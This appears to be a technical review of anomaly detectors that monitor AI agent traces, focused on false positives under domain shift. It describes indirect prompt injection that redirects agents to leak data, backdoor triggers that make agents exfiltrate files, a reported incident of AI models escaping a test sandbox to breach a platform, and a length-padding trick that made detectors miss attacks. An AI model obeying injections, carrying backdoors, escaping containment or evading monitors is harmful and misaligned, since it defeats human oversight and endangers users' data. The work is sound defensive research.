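# Training behavioural anomaly detectors across domains to reduce false positives for AI agents

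## How anomaly detectors watch AI agents, and what a false positive costs

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools. It may search a mailbox, read a file, run code or make a payment, and the model receives the output of each call before choosing its next step. One run of an agent on one task is a session, and the recorded steps of a session are its trace. A behavioural anomaly detector scores each trace by how abnormal it looks. High scores raise alerts, which go to a human analyst or trigger an automatic response. An alert on a harmless session is a false positive.

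In July 2026 an autonomous agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an anomaly-detection pipeline over its security logs first detected the intrusion. OpenAI confirmed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the intruders were its own models, which had escaped their isolated test environment during an evaluation of their hacking skills.

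Studies define a bad session differently, though their scoring methods overlap a good deal. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, look for agents that an outsider has hijacked. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker builds into an agent or its tools and that a trigger later activates. Other researchers look for ordinary faults. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, label a trace anomalous if the agent strays from the expected path, loops or hits an error. *TrajAD* (2026) also covers mistakes that no attacker caused.

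### From a trace to numbers

Suppose that a user asks an office assistant to pay the March invoice from a paper supplier. The trace might look like this (the example is invented):

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_email` | "invoice March" | 2 messages | 0.9 |
| 2 | `read_email` | message 418 | invoice, 1,900 characters | 0.4 |
| 3 | `look_up_payee` | "Norwood Paper" | account on file | 0.6 |
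| 4 | `send_payment` | 312.40 to that account | confirmed | 1.8 |
| 5 | `send_email` | to the user: "Paid" | sent | 0.5 |

Suppose the invoice email contains a line in white text instructing the agent to send the company's address book to an outside address. If the model obeys, step 3 might become a call to `export_contacts` with a result of 40,000 characters, and step 4 an email to that address. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. A hijacked agent still has to act through its tools, as Abbasi and colleagues point out, so the record of its tool calls is a natural place to look for evidence.

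Collecting such records is routine engineering. Pathak and colleagues logged every agent step, tool call and model call using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for following a request through a distributed software system. Each log entry is timed and linked to the entry that triggered it.

Most detectors work on a list of numbers, called features, that software computes from the raw record. A detector can only pick up differences that show up in those features. The simplest features are tool counts. The list has one position for each tool in the training data, and each position holds the number of calls to that tool in the trace. The invoice trace has a 1 in five positions and a 0 everywhere else.

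Counts don't record the order of the calls, so many detectors add sequence features. Sanna counts the loops and the distinct pairs and triples of consecutive actions, and measures the longest run of repeats and the share of steps that depend on earlier data. The invoice trace has four distinct pairs and no repeats. A detector can also process the calls in order. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested is a gated recurrent unit, a neural network that reads tool names one at a time and updates a running summary.

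A detector can measure timings and sizes without knowing the tools' names. The invoice session spent 4.2 seconds in its tools, and its largest result was 1,900 characters, compared with 40,000 in the hijacked version. In Sanna's example, a backdoored agent pauses 0.05 seconds between steps, while a harmless one pauses 2.3 seconds. The backdoored agent then spends 15.2 seconds on a single step while it gathers data to steal. His full set has 51 features: 10 for timing, 15 for sequence, 12 for tool use and 14 for the flow of data in and out.

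None of this captures what the text means, so designers use embeddings. A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Abbasi and colleagues write each step as one string (tool name, arguments, result), embed it with an encoder they leave unchanged, and pass the sequence of embeddings to a small transformer, which produces the score.

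Features measured in seconds and in characters have very different scales, so the last step is usually to standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated from the training data. The detector keeps using these same values in other domains.

It is less clear which features matter most. Pathak and colleagues' data cover 16 features of token use, latency, path, prompt and model. The path features (the numbers of tool calls, steps, distinct steps and agents) ranked highest for both of the detectors they analysed. Their labelling rule probably explains part of this. They counted any session in which an agent or tool ran more than once as a cycle, and therefore as anomalous, and comparing total steps with distinct steps more or less applies the same rule.

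### How the main detector types produce a score

Once the features are chosen, each session is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The methods differ in how they use the training points.

An isolation forest identifies outliers by how easily they can be separated from the other data. Training builds many trees, each from a random sample of the training traces. To build a tree, the algorithm picks a random feature and splits the sample at a random point between that feature's lowest and highest values. It splits each part the same way until every trace is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. The algorithm then applies the same cuts to a new trace. A trace in a crowded region goes through many cuts, while one at or beyond the edge of the training data goes through only a few. The usual score is 2 to the power of −h/c, where h is the trace's average number of cuts over all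 trees and c is the average expected for a sample of that size. A score near 1 means that the trace was easy to isolate.

An autoencoder is a neural network with a bottleneck. Its first half compresses the features, say from 51 numbers to 8, and its second half estimates the original 51 from those 8. Training minimises the average squared difference between input and output on normal traces. The network can't copy its input through the bottleneck, so it has to rely on regularities in those traces. For example, long sessions tend to have more tool calls, and payments tend to follow a payee look-up. The network reconstructs a trace less accurately when it breaks those regularities, and the size of the error is the anomaly score.

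A third family draws a boundary around the normal data. Support vector data description (SVDD) finds the smallest sphere that holds most of the training points. It chooses the centre a and radius R that minimise R² + C·Σξᵢ, where ξᵢ is the amount by which the squared distance of training trace i from the centre exceeds R² (zero for traces inside), and C sets the penalty for leaving a trace outside. The score of a new trace is its squared distance from the centre minus R². Ordinary behaviour rarely forms a sphere, so practitioners first map the features into another space, where a sphere corresponds to a curved boundary in the original space. The one-class support vector machine is a similar method that separates the data from the origin with a plane instead.

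A classifier learns to tell harmless traces from attacked ones by training on labelled examples of both. Logistic regression, the simplest method, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of attack. Random forests and XGBoost combine many decision trees, and XGBoost adds each new tree to correct errors left by the earlier ones. Sanna trained a random forest and a linear support vector machine on equal numbers of harmless and backdoored traces.

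The literature calls all of these methods anomaly detectors, but they learn from different data. Isolation forests (as agent studies tend to use them), autoencoders and boundary methods learn only from normal traces. They can flag new attacks, but they also give high scores to harmless sessions that do something new. A classifier learns from both attacks and harmless sessions, and its score reflects how much a trace resembles the attacks relative to the harmless sessions. Novelty alone need not raise that score. However, a trace that resembles neither group can land on either side of the boundary for reasons that have little to do with danger, so a new kind of attack may pass. Sanna explicitly leaves attacks absent from the training data out of scope.

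Computer security faced much the same trade-off decades ago. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) contrasts anomaly detection, which treats anything unusual for a user or machine as suspect, with signature detection, which looks for patterns defined in advance as bad. Anomaly detection can catch new attacks that signatures miss, but an attacker may gradually train the system to treat his activity as normal. For AI agents, the difficulty of labelling data also matters. Pathak and colleagues got the best results from XGBoost, with SVDD close behind on one of their two datasets, but still judged methods trained only on normal behaviour more practical because annotation is costly and difficult.

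### What counts as a new domain

Pathak and colleagues note that an agent can take a different path on a second run even with the same model, instructions and request. A detector has to tolerate at least this much variation. A change of domain is a larger shift in the source of the traces, and "domain" can mean several quite different things.

The task area may change while the tools stay the same. If the office assistant stops paying invoices and starts arranging meetings, the mix of calls and the length of sessions shift. The tools may also change. If the company switches to mail software whose sending function has another name, the tool counts change even though the agent behaves as before. Abbasi and colleagues measure the change in tools with tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test data that use a tool also seen in training. If two of the five calls in the invoice trace went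 to new tools, coverage would be 60%.

Experiments often change the task area and the tools at the same time. AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic traces, covers email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks, and no tool appears in more than one area. Holding out an area for testing therefore also removes its tools from the training data, so researchers need further controls to tell which change hurt the detector's performance. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, it was mostly the change of tools.

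A third change is the model inside the agent. An organisation may keep its tasks and tools but swap one company's language model for another's, which can alter the agent's speed, output length and how it plans. Sanna built his dataset around this case, with 1,198 traces from six models on 100 tasks.

The training and test data can also come from different sources. Abbasi and colleagues train detectors on AgentDrift, whose traces a language model wrote, and test them on AgentDojo, a benchmark for which they had recordings of real agent runs. The two datasets also differ in their tools, how the attacks work and what a positive label means. An AgentDojo run counts as compromised if the attacker achieved their goal. Where that goal was only to obstruct the agent, any run that left the user's task unfinished counts as compromised.

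The largest shift between domains is from people to agents. Companies have years of records of employees logging in, opening files and sending mail, but a detector trained on them may flag heavy activity that is normal for an agent. An agent can work through the night without a pause and issue calls faster than anyone types. The action log from the Hugging Face intrusion held more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face.

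### Thresholds, error rates and rare attacks

A detector raises an alert only when a score reaches a threshold. A designer who has only normal traces can set the threshold at a high percentile of those traces' scores. At the 99th percentile, about 1% of the training sessions would raise an alert. With labelled attacks, there are other options. For example, Abbasi and colleagues set their main threshold so that the detector flags 80% of the attacks in the training data. A threshold set on training data and kept unchanged for new data is called a training threshold.

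Three rates describe a detector's performance at a given threshold. Recall is the share of bad sessions the detector flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless sessions it flags. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are bad, and it is the rate analysts experience directly, because it determines how often an alert is worth opening.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, it can stay high while false positives make the alerts useless. For example, suppose four harmless sessions score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, two bad ones score 0.6 and 0.7, and the threshold is 0.5. The AUROC is 1 and the FPR is 0. If a new domain adds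 0.3 to every score, the order doesn't change and the AUROC is still 1, but three of the four harmless sessions now reach the threshold, so the FPR rises to 75%.

Precision also depends on something outside the detector, namely how common bad sessions are. If p is the share of sessions that are bad, then

precision = p·recall / (p·recall + (1 − p)·FPR).

The numerator is the share of all sessions that are bad and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all sessions that are flagged for any reason. When p is small, the harmless sessions outnumber the bad ones so heavily that even a modest FPR swamps the true alerts. Take 10,000 sessions of which 1% are attacked, and a detector with 90% recall:

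| | FPR 5% | FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts (of 100 attacked sessions) | 90 | 90 |
| False alerts (of 9,900 harmless sessions) | 495 | 4,950 |
| Precision | 15% | under 2% |

For half of the alerts to be real at this recall, the FPR would have to come down to about 0.9%.

Axelsson argued that when intrusions are rare, the share of a detector's alarms that are real depends almost entirely on its false alarm rate. He imagined a small network that logs a million audit records a day, about twenty of which belong to two intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. He made clear that his inputs were assumptions, and an agent monitor that scores whole sessions faces a less extreme ratio of normal to malicious cases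 than one that scores single log records. Nobody knows the true share of hijacked sessions, but it is likely to be small.

Published test results tend to look much better than this because test sets contain so many bad sessions. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. In Pathak and colleagues' larger dataset, from a stock-market assistant, about 62% of the test traces were anomalous, and the isolation forest reached a precision of 87%. Its reported scores imply that it flagged 63 of about 271 normal traces, an FPR of 23%, even though it was trained on data from the same system. At the same error rates, precision would be about 4% if 1% of sessions were bad. On the same traces, SVDD raised 9 false alerts (3%) and XGBoost raised one. But on the smaller dataset, from a research-writing assistant, SVDD flagged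 12 of about 49 normal traces. These counts are small, and the smaller dataset's two annotators disagreed fairly often, so some of the "false" alerts may reflect questionable labels. Abbasi and colleagues measured precision for rare attacks directly, and one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of only 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacked.

The harm from these false alerts depends on what happens after an alert. If an analyst spends ten minutes reading each flagged session, the 495 false alerts in the example take up about two working weeks. False alerts can also erode trust. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships suggested to him that most people would lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms were false. Analysts who have stopped trusting a detector may then miss a real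 alert.

Automatic responses are faster, but they make each false positive more disruptive. *TrajAD* describes a monitor that halts the agent before its next step as soon as it finds an anomaly. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, goes further in *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*. Past a set severity, software saves the agent's state, revokes its credentials and tells dependent systems to switch to a fallback, and AWS wants more than one person to authorise the agent's return. This is the right response to a hijacked agent, but when a harmless agent has only used an unfamiliar tool, it interrupts a task, disrupts workflows and takes up several people's time. More organisations may soon face this trade-off. Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the cybersecurity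 agency CISA and the National Security Agency) have listed ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue agents, including detection and response.

### The competing remedies

Some proposals for lowering the false positive rate would widen the training data, either by pooling traces from many agents, tools and models or by using the much larger stock of records left by employees and computer systems. A more targeted version adds hard negatives, which are harmless sessions built to resemble attacked ones, so that the detector is less likely to flag sessions merely for being unusual. Per-agent profiling narrows the data instead. AWS argues that a coding agent and an agent that answers questions from documents behave so differently that generic thresholds will either raise false alarms or miss things, and it recommends a separate baseline for each. *TraceAegis* (2025) derives rules about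 the order and meaning of an agent's steps from traces of its execution. An action monitor needs no record of normal behaviour, because it prompts a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. The simplest option is recalibration, which resets the threshold using some data from the new domain and leaves the detector unchanged, so it can help only if the detector still ranks bad sessions above harmless ones.

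## Why a detector misfires on unfamiliar tools and tasks

The right remedy for false positives depends on their cause. To look for causes, Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on one collection of traces and tested them on new tasks, traces with hidden tool names, and a new domain. None of the eleven evaluations they audited reports tool coverage for every test or keeps every test tool out of training, so there was little earlier evidence on how new tools affect detectors.

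### Two collections of traces

The training data come from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026). The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote each trace in a single call, including the tools' results and a label for every step, so no tool ever ran. The 12,536 traces have 3 to 11 steps each, and the five domains have 103 tools in total.

In 5,536 of the traces, the agent obeys an injected instruction. In one example, a user asks a bank's assistant to apply for a loan and check the fees. The fee look-up returns the fees along with a fake policy that requires sending sensitive information to an outside address, and the agent registers that address as a payment beneficiary. Another 1,500 traces contain an attack that the agent refuses. The rest are harmless and consist of 4,000 ordinary sessions and 1,500 hard negatives, which resemble attacks. In one hard negative, an email asks the reader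 to forward a document to the company's own audit address.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain checked 1,200 traces by hand and put label correctness at 99.6%. However, banking has only 256 traces in which the attacker takes over the rest of the session, against 720 in each other domain, so comparisons that involve banking are less reliable. Banking has fewer of these traces because none of its tools sends a message, which led the generator to keep proposing illegal steps.

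*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is closer to real use, with language models calling working tools in four simulated environments (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank). It pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 security tests. Ordinary code checks the environment to see whether the attacker's goal was met, because an injection might also fool a language model acting as the judge.

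Abbasi and colleagues used recorded AgentDojo runs from five models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After dropping runs with fewer than two tool calls, they had 392 harmless runs and 2,294 compromised ones, plus 4,987 unsuccessful attacks that they scored separately. GPT-4o accounts for 81% of the compromised runs, and there are few harmless runs, so the results on AgentDojo are rougher than those on AgentDrift.

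### The detectors and their threshold

The detectors differ mainly in which parts of the trace they use:

| Detector | Input |
|---|---|
| Behaviour-only regression | Ten features, including session length, number of distinct tools, arguments per call and length of results |
| Combined regression | The same ten features plus a count for each tool |
| Sequence model | The order of the tool names plus the ten features |
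| Step-embedding detector | An embedding of each step's tool name, arguments and result |
| Word-based detector | Single words and word pairs from the full text of every step |

The two regressions and the word-based detector are all logistic regressions. The sequence model is a gated recurrent unit. The step-embedding detector reimplements a design that Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) published in *DriftNet* without releasing their code. Abbasi and colleagues also ran a released action monitor, which they didn't train.

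Every detector scores a session after the session ends, and the attacker doesn't adapt to the detector. In training, refused attacks and hard negatives count as harmless. The researchers measured recall and false positive rate at the threshold that flags 80% of the training attacks.

The standard test set has 831 attacked traces, 600 ordinary harmless traces and 225 hard negatives, and all of its tools also appear in training. On this set the sequence model outperforms both regressions, with an AUROC of 0.936 and an FPR of 4.5%. The combined regression has an AUROC of 0.879 and an FPR of 19.2%, and the behaviour-only regression has an AUROC of 0.830 and an FPR of 28.4%.

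### Hiding the tool names

To isolate the effect of new tools, Abbasi and colleagues replaced tool names in the test traces with "unknown" and changed nothing else. They masked increasing random shares of the 103 names until none remained. For tool coverage, a tool counts as known if it occurs in the harmless training traces. The agents' behaviour in the traces stays the same, so any change in the scores comes from how the detector handles the names.

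| | AUROC, coverage 1 | AUROC, coverage 0 | FPR, coverage 1 | FPR, coverage 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| Combined regression | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Behaviour-only regression | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |

When every name is hidden, the ranking of the three detectors by false positives reverses. The detector with the fewest false positives on the standard test now flags nearly three out of four harmless sessions.

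The combined regression's AUROC falls gradually, to 0.853 at 78% coverage, 0.825 at 48% and 0.800 at 23%. At 48% it is level with the behaviour-only regression, whose score doesn't depend on which tools are known. The sequence model also drops below the combined regression between 78% and 48%. An organisation that replaced about half of its agents' tools could therefore lose all the advantage of the more elaborate detectors.

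The behaviour-only regression still depends partly on tool names. Two of its features count calls to tools whose names contain words such as "send" or "delete", and the masking didn't change those features. A real replacement tool with an unusual name could change them.

### Holding out a whole domain

A new deployment usually brings new tasks and new tools. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by training on four AgentDrift domains and testing on the fifth. The domains share no tools, so coverage was zero. The table gives each detector's AUROC on the same domain when that domain was included in the training data and when it was held out.

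| | Medical | Banking | Web | Email | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-only regression | 0.793 → 0.808 | 0.832 → 0.854 | 0.886 → 0.896 | 0.804 → 0.792 | 0.845 → 0.852 |
| Combined regression | 0.786 → 0.745 | 0.853 → 0.828 | 0.927 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.739 | 0.894 → 0.814 |
| Sequence model | 0.916 → 0.639 | 0.915 → 0.736 | 0.925 → 0.726 | 0.966 → 0.671 | 0.944 → 0.695 |

The behaviour-only regression's score barely changes. In each of the five domains, the sequence model loses about 0.18 to 0.30 and performs worst. The combined regression falls between the two.

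Some of these reversals are better supported than others. The researchers counted a reversal only if one detector was clearly ahead before the domain was held out and clearly behind afterwards, after correcting for five comparisons. By that rule, the combined regression fell behind the behaviour-only one in three domains (web, email and coding), and the sequence model fell behind the combined regression in four (all but web). The researchers had not anticipated the sequence model's reversal in their analysis plan, so they treat it as exploratory.

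A more serious reservation is that the reversal did not appear consistently on AgentDojo. When Abbasi and colleagues ran a similar test on its recorded runs, holding out one of the four environments at a time, the combined regression did not consistently do worse than the behaviour-only one. However, a few hundred harmless runs across four environments are too few for very fine comparisons. AgentDrift is an extreme case because its sets of tools are completely separate, whereas real organisations tend to keep some tools when they add others. The reversal is a demonstrated risk, but its size in real deployments is unknown.

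The two detectors that use the content of each step did much better. In the held-out domains, the step-embedding detector's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.959, and the word-based detector's was at least 0.980. The word-based result is suspiciously good, given how AgentDrift was made.

### Unseen tasks with familiar tools

New tasks alone had little effect on AUROC. AgentDrift has a second split in which no task appears in both the training and test data. On its 35 unseen tasks, the combined regression's AUROC was 0.023 higher than on the standard test, and the sequence model's was 0.020 lower. Both differences could be due to chance. All tasks in an AgentDrift domain draw on the same set of tools, so coverage stays at 100%.

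Pinjari and Saint-Germain had also tested their original detector on unseen tasks. It flagged 2.9% of the hard negatives and none of the 218 refused attacks.

The cast of invented people and companies in each trace could also inflate the results. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that in four of the five domains, most casts appear in only one kind of trace, because several generation jobs started at the same time and each made its own casts. Looking up the cast in the training data was enough to classify 86% of the test traces correctly. This didn't matter much for Abbasi and colleagues' detectors. Re-splitting the data five times so that no cast appeared in both the training and test sets produced no clear drop in AUROC for any detector.

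An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding on tasks. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained a detector on tool names, a numerical code for the arguments and the length of results. The traces came from RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks and 34 tools. The AUROC was 0.898 with a random split of the traces, but fell to 0.640 when the test tasks were new.

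The likely explanation is that tasks in RAS-Eval use different subsets of the tools. Zavrak argues that his detector had memorised which tools go with which task, which doesn't help on a new task. In AgentDrift, by contrast, a regression on tool counts alone scored 0.777 on the standard test and 0.788 on unseen tasks. So a new task lowers a detector's score mainly when it changes which tools the agent uses. The comparison is imperfect, since the two studies use different data and detectors, and Zavrak's lower figure varied a lot between three runs (a standard deviation of 0.106). He also didn't report tool coverage, so it's unclear how much of the loss came from new tools and how much from new combinations of familiar ones.

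Meaning-based features suffered less in his experiment too. A detector that used embeddings of the arguments and results fell from 0.992 to 0.891.

### How an unknown tool raises the score

The combined regression is simple enough to show exactly where the false positives come from. It calculates a logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds that a session is an attack:

logit = (tool weights · standardised tool counts) + (behaviour weights · standardised behaviour features) + b

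where b is a constant. The probability is then 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)).

Suppose the training sessions call `send_email` 0.2 times on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 (invented figures). A session that never calls it has a standardised count of (0 − 0.2) / 0.5 = −0.4. An ordinary session has small negative values like this for most tools and larger positive values for the few it uses. But if all of a session's tools are new, none of its calls are counted, so every counted tool has its "never used" value. No training session has this pattern, because each one used at least one counted tool.

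The tool part of the formula is then the same number for every session in the new domain. In Abbasi and colleagues' five held-out tests, this number was between 1.65 and 1.90 logits. Only 11% to 15% of the training sessions had a tool contribution that high. The contribution averages zero over the training set because the standardised counts average zero.

A harmless session with an average tool contribution might have an attack probability of 0.10, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 9 and a logit of −2.20. If all its tools are replaced by unknown ones and this adds 1.8 logits, the logit rises to −0.40 and the probability to about 0.40. The odds have increased sixfold although the agent did nothing differently. Any threshold between 0.10 and 0.40 now produces a false positive. Attacked sessions also score higher, so recall rises along with the false positive rate.

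The sign of the constant depends on the weights of the tools that are now missing. With other training data, the constant could have been negative, and the detector would have missed attacks instead of raising false alarms.

Adding the same constant to every session doesn't change their order, so it can't explain why AUROC falls within a held-out domain. Training fits the behaviour and tool weights together, so each set compensates for what the other leaves out. When the tool counts carry no information, the ranking depends on behaviour weights that were fitted to complement them. The behaviour-only regression, fitted without tool counts, ranks the held-out sessions better.

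At intermediate coverage, the shift varies between sessions. The score of a session with four unknown tools can move by a different amount from the score of a session with one, which probably changes how sessions rank as well.

The sequence model has a related problem. It represents each tool by a vector of 32 numbers learned in training, and it uses one extra vector for any tool it can't identify. No training trace contains an unidentified tool, so training never fits the extra vector to the data. Only weight decay, a routine part of training that pulls all parameters towards zero, changes this vector, and it makes the vector much smaller than the others. In a held-out domain, the model receives this meaningless vector at every step.

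The effect is much larger than in the regression. The part of the model that handles tool names raised the scores of harmless sessions in held-out domains by an average of 6.5 logits relative to harmless training sessions, compared with 0.5 on the standard test. A shift of 6.5 logits would take a session from a probability of 0.01 to about 0.87. The direction of the error also depended on the random values from which training started, with some copies of the model scoring too high and others too low. When the researchers hid some tool names during training so that the model learned how to handle an unknown tool, its ranking reversal disappeared, which is good evidence that the untrained vector was responsible.

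Untrained inputs don't account for every false positive, however. The step-embedding detector has no untrained inputs, because its encoder turns any tool name into an ordinary embedding, but its scores for harmless sessions still rose by 5.2 to 7.4 logits in the medical, coding and web domains. Its AUROC stayed above 0.90 in those domains, so scores for attacked sessions must mostly have risen too. When scores rise like this, a fixed threshold can flag harmless sessions even if the detector still ranks most attacked sessions above them.

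### A cue that holds in only one collection

A detector can also learn a pattern that holds in its training data but is absent or reversed elsewhere. The clearest example in Abbasi and colleagues' experiments is the length of the tools' results.

In the behaviour-only regression, the average length of a session's results has the largest weight of any feature, at −1.86, so shorter results raise the score. If a harmless session's results are one standard deviation shorter than the training average and its other features stay the same, its score rises by 1.86 logits, about as much as the combined regression adds when every tool is unknown. An agent whose new tools return only "done" could look hijacked for this reason alone.

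The cue doesn't seem to come from the attacks themselves. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that injected results average 189 characters, compared with 88 for all results, because they contain both the requested data and the attacker's text. Attacked AgentDrift traces are short because even their harmless steps have short results, which Abbasi and colleagues suspect reflects a tendency of the model that generated them.

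The behaviour-only regression relies heavily on this habit. Without its two length features (the average and the maximum), its AUROC fell by 0.11 to 0.22 in every held-out domain. Those two features alone scored within about 0.05 of the full model. So the detector that looked steadiest in the held-out test was mostly measuring text length, and it stayed steady because the same language model wrote all five domains.

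In AgentDojo the pattern is reversed. Compromised runs have slightly longer results on average than harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.558 for length alone, so a rule that treats short results as suspicious does slightly worse than guessing. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo runs better than chance, though the two collections differ in too many ways to attribute the failure to length alone.

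An attacker can also exploit the cue, since he writes part of the results. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the injected result in each attacked AgentDrift test trace. Recall fell from 77% to 3% for the combined regression, from 68% to zero for the sequence model, and from 80% to 53% for the step-embedding detector. They measured only the detectors' scores, not whether an agent would still obey the longer text.

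Wording reveals the source of a trace even more than length does. The token "2026" appears in 74% of AgentDrift's ordinary harmless training traces, but in under 5% of the attacked ones and none of the hard negatives. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that 29% of the injected results use an address at the same made-up domain, and that three-quarters of the hard negatives mention $5,000. These patterns occur in all five domains, so the word-based detector's near-perfect score on a held-out domain is weak evidence that it can recognise a hijacked agent. Similarly, in AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases occurs in 99.6% of the compromised runs and in none of the harmless ones.

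Classifiers that look for injected instructions in a single piece of text also depend on the data source, as detectors that score whole traces do. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), one such classifier, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo and 66.9% of those in another agent benchmark, τ-bench. The flagged results contained no instructions, and a typical one confirmed a password change. On AgentDojo, those alerts would have stopped 69% of the tasks.

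Other classifiers in the same comparison flagged under 1% of the tool results on both benchmarks, so the problem is avoidable. A classifier's false positive rate on ordinary text did not predict its rate on tool results, but its rank on one agent benchmark predicted its rank on the other fairly well.

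## The case for training one detector on many agents and tasks

A detector trained on one agent can't distinguish the habits that matter from those that are incidental. If every harmless session in the training data pauses for about two seconds between steps, the detector learns that pause as part of normal behaviour, even if it only reflects the speed of one model. Pooled training combines the traces of several agents, tasks or models in one training set. The argument for it is that training on many kinds of normal behaviour should stop the detector from treating one agent's particulars as the rule.

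In an invented example, agent A's harmless sessions pause for 2.0 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and agent B's pause for 0.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A simple detector scores each session by how many standard deviations its pause is from the training average. If the detector is trained only on A, a typical harmless session from B is 5 standard deviations from the average and triggers a false alert. If it is trained on equal numbers of sessions from A and B, the average is 1.25 seconds and the standard deviation is about 0.78, so the same session is less than 1 standard deviation from the average and triggers no alert.

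Pooling can also make the detector miss attacks. If a hijacked session of agent A pauses for only 0.6 seconds, that is nearly 5 standard deviations from normal for a detector trained on A alone, but only 0.8 for the pooled detector, which misses it. Pooling also reduces false positives only for agents whose behaviour is within the range covered by the pool. A new agent that pauses for 4 seconds is still 3.5 standard deviations from normal.

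A classifier can avoid some of this. If pauses are about as long in harmless sessions as in attacked ones across many agents, training gives pause length little weight. Pooling also helps with new agents, which have no history of their own, and one shared detector is easier to maintain than dozens of separate ones.

### Six models, tested on each other

Sanna tested the effect of changing only the model inside the agent. His 1,198 traces come from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek Chat V3.1, and half of each model's traces contain a backdoor. The 100 tasks are split equally among web research, data analysis, coding and multi-step reasoning.

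He simulated two kinds of backdoor. For the first, he added three to five malicious examples to the agent's instructions. When a request contained a word such as "confidential", the agent gathered data files and put a summary of them in its answer. For the second, he replaced the tools for reading files, fetching web pages and querying databases with versions that also sent the data to a simulated outside address.

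For each of six models, Sanna trained a random forest of 100 trees on 160 traces, using his 51 features, and tested it on all six. When the training and test models were the same, accuracy averaged 92.7%, ranging from 82% for GPT-5.1 to 100% for Llama 4. When they differed, it averaged 49.2%, which is no better than guessing.

The best score for a detector trained on one model and tested on another was 54.0%, from GPT-OSS to GPT-5.1. Sanna suggests that models from the same company share some habits, but guessing would often produce a score that high, and this was the best of 30 pairs. The figure also doesn't fit his description of the tests, because scores on a test set of 40 traces must be multiples of 2.5%.

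Accuracy doesn't distinguish false positives from missed detections. With equal numbers of harmless and backdoored sessions, a detector scores 50% whether it flags every session or none. The 49.2% accuracy shows that the detectors stopped working on other models, but not whether they raised many false alerts or few alerts at all, or whether they still ranked backdoored sessions above harmless ones.

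### Which features differ between models

To find the cause, Sanna measured how much each feature varies across the six models by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. He called a feature unstable if this ratio was at least 0.8 and stable if it was below 0.2.

| Features | Stable | In between | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing (10) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sequence (15) | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Tool use (12) | 2 | 9 | 1 |
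| Data flow (14) | 4 | 8 | 2 |

He concludes that timing causes most of the failure. This is plausible, since models run at different speeds, but the table shows only that timings vary, not that the detectors relied on them. Retraining the detectors without the timing features would test his conclusion directly.

The stable features may be less useful than they look. Four of them, including the share of steps that depend on earlier data, have a ratio of 0.000. A feature with the same average in six different models probably hardly varies, in which case it can't help find a backdoor. Sanna agrees that the stable features alone can't separate harmless from backdoored sessions well enough.

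The feature that best revealed a backdoor also differed between models. It was the complexity of the data flow for GPT-5.1, the variety of tools for Claude and the average duration of a step for Grok. All of these signals were weak. The largest difference between the harmless and backdoored averages was a third of a standard deviation, and if the feature followed a bell curve, a cut-off on it alone would classify only about 57% of sessions correctly. Sanna attributes the high accuracy to the forest combining many weak signals. That is possible, but such small differences are hard to reconcile with his report that agents with the first kind of backdoor read 12.3 files per session on average, compared with 2.1 for harmless ones.

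### Pooling, voting and naming the model

Sanna then compared three ways of covering all six models:

| Approach | Accuracy on the model it was trained on | Accuracy on the other models |
|---|---|---|
| One detector per model | 92.7% | 49.2% |

| Approach | Accuracy over all six models |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of the six detectors | 62.8% |
| Pooled training | 89.8% |
| Pooled training with the model's identity as a feature | 90.6% |

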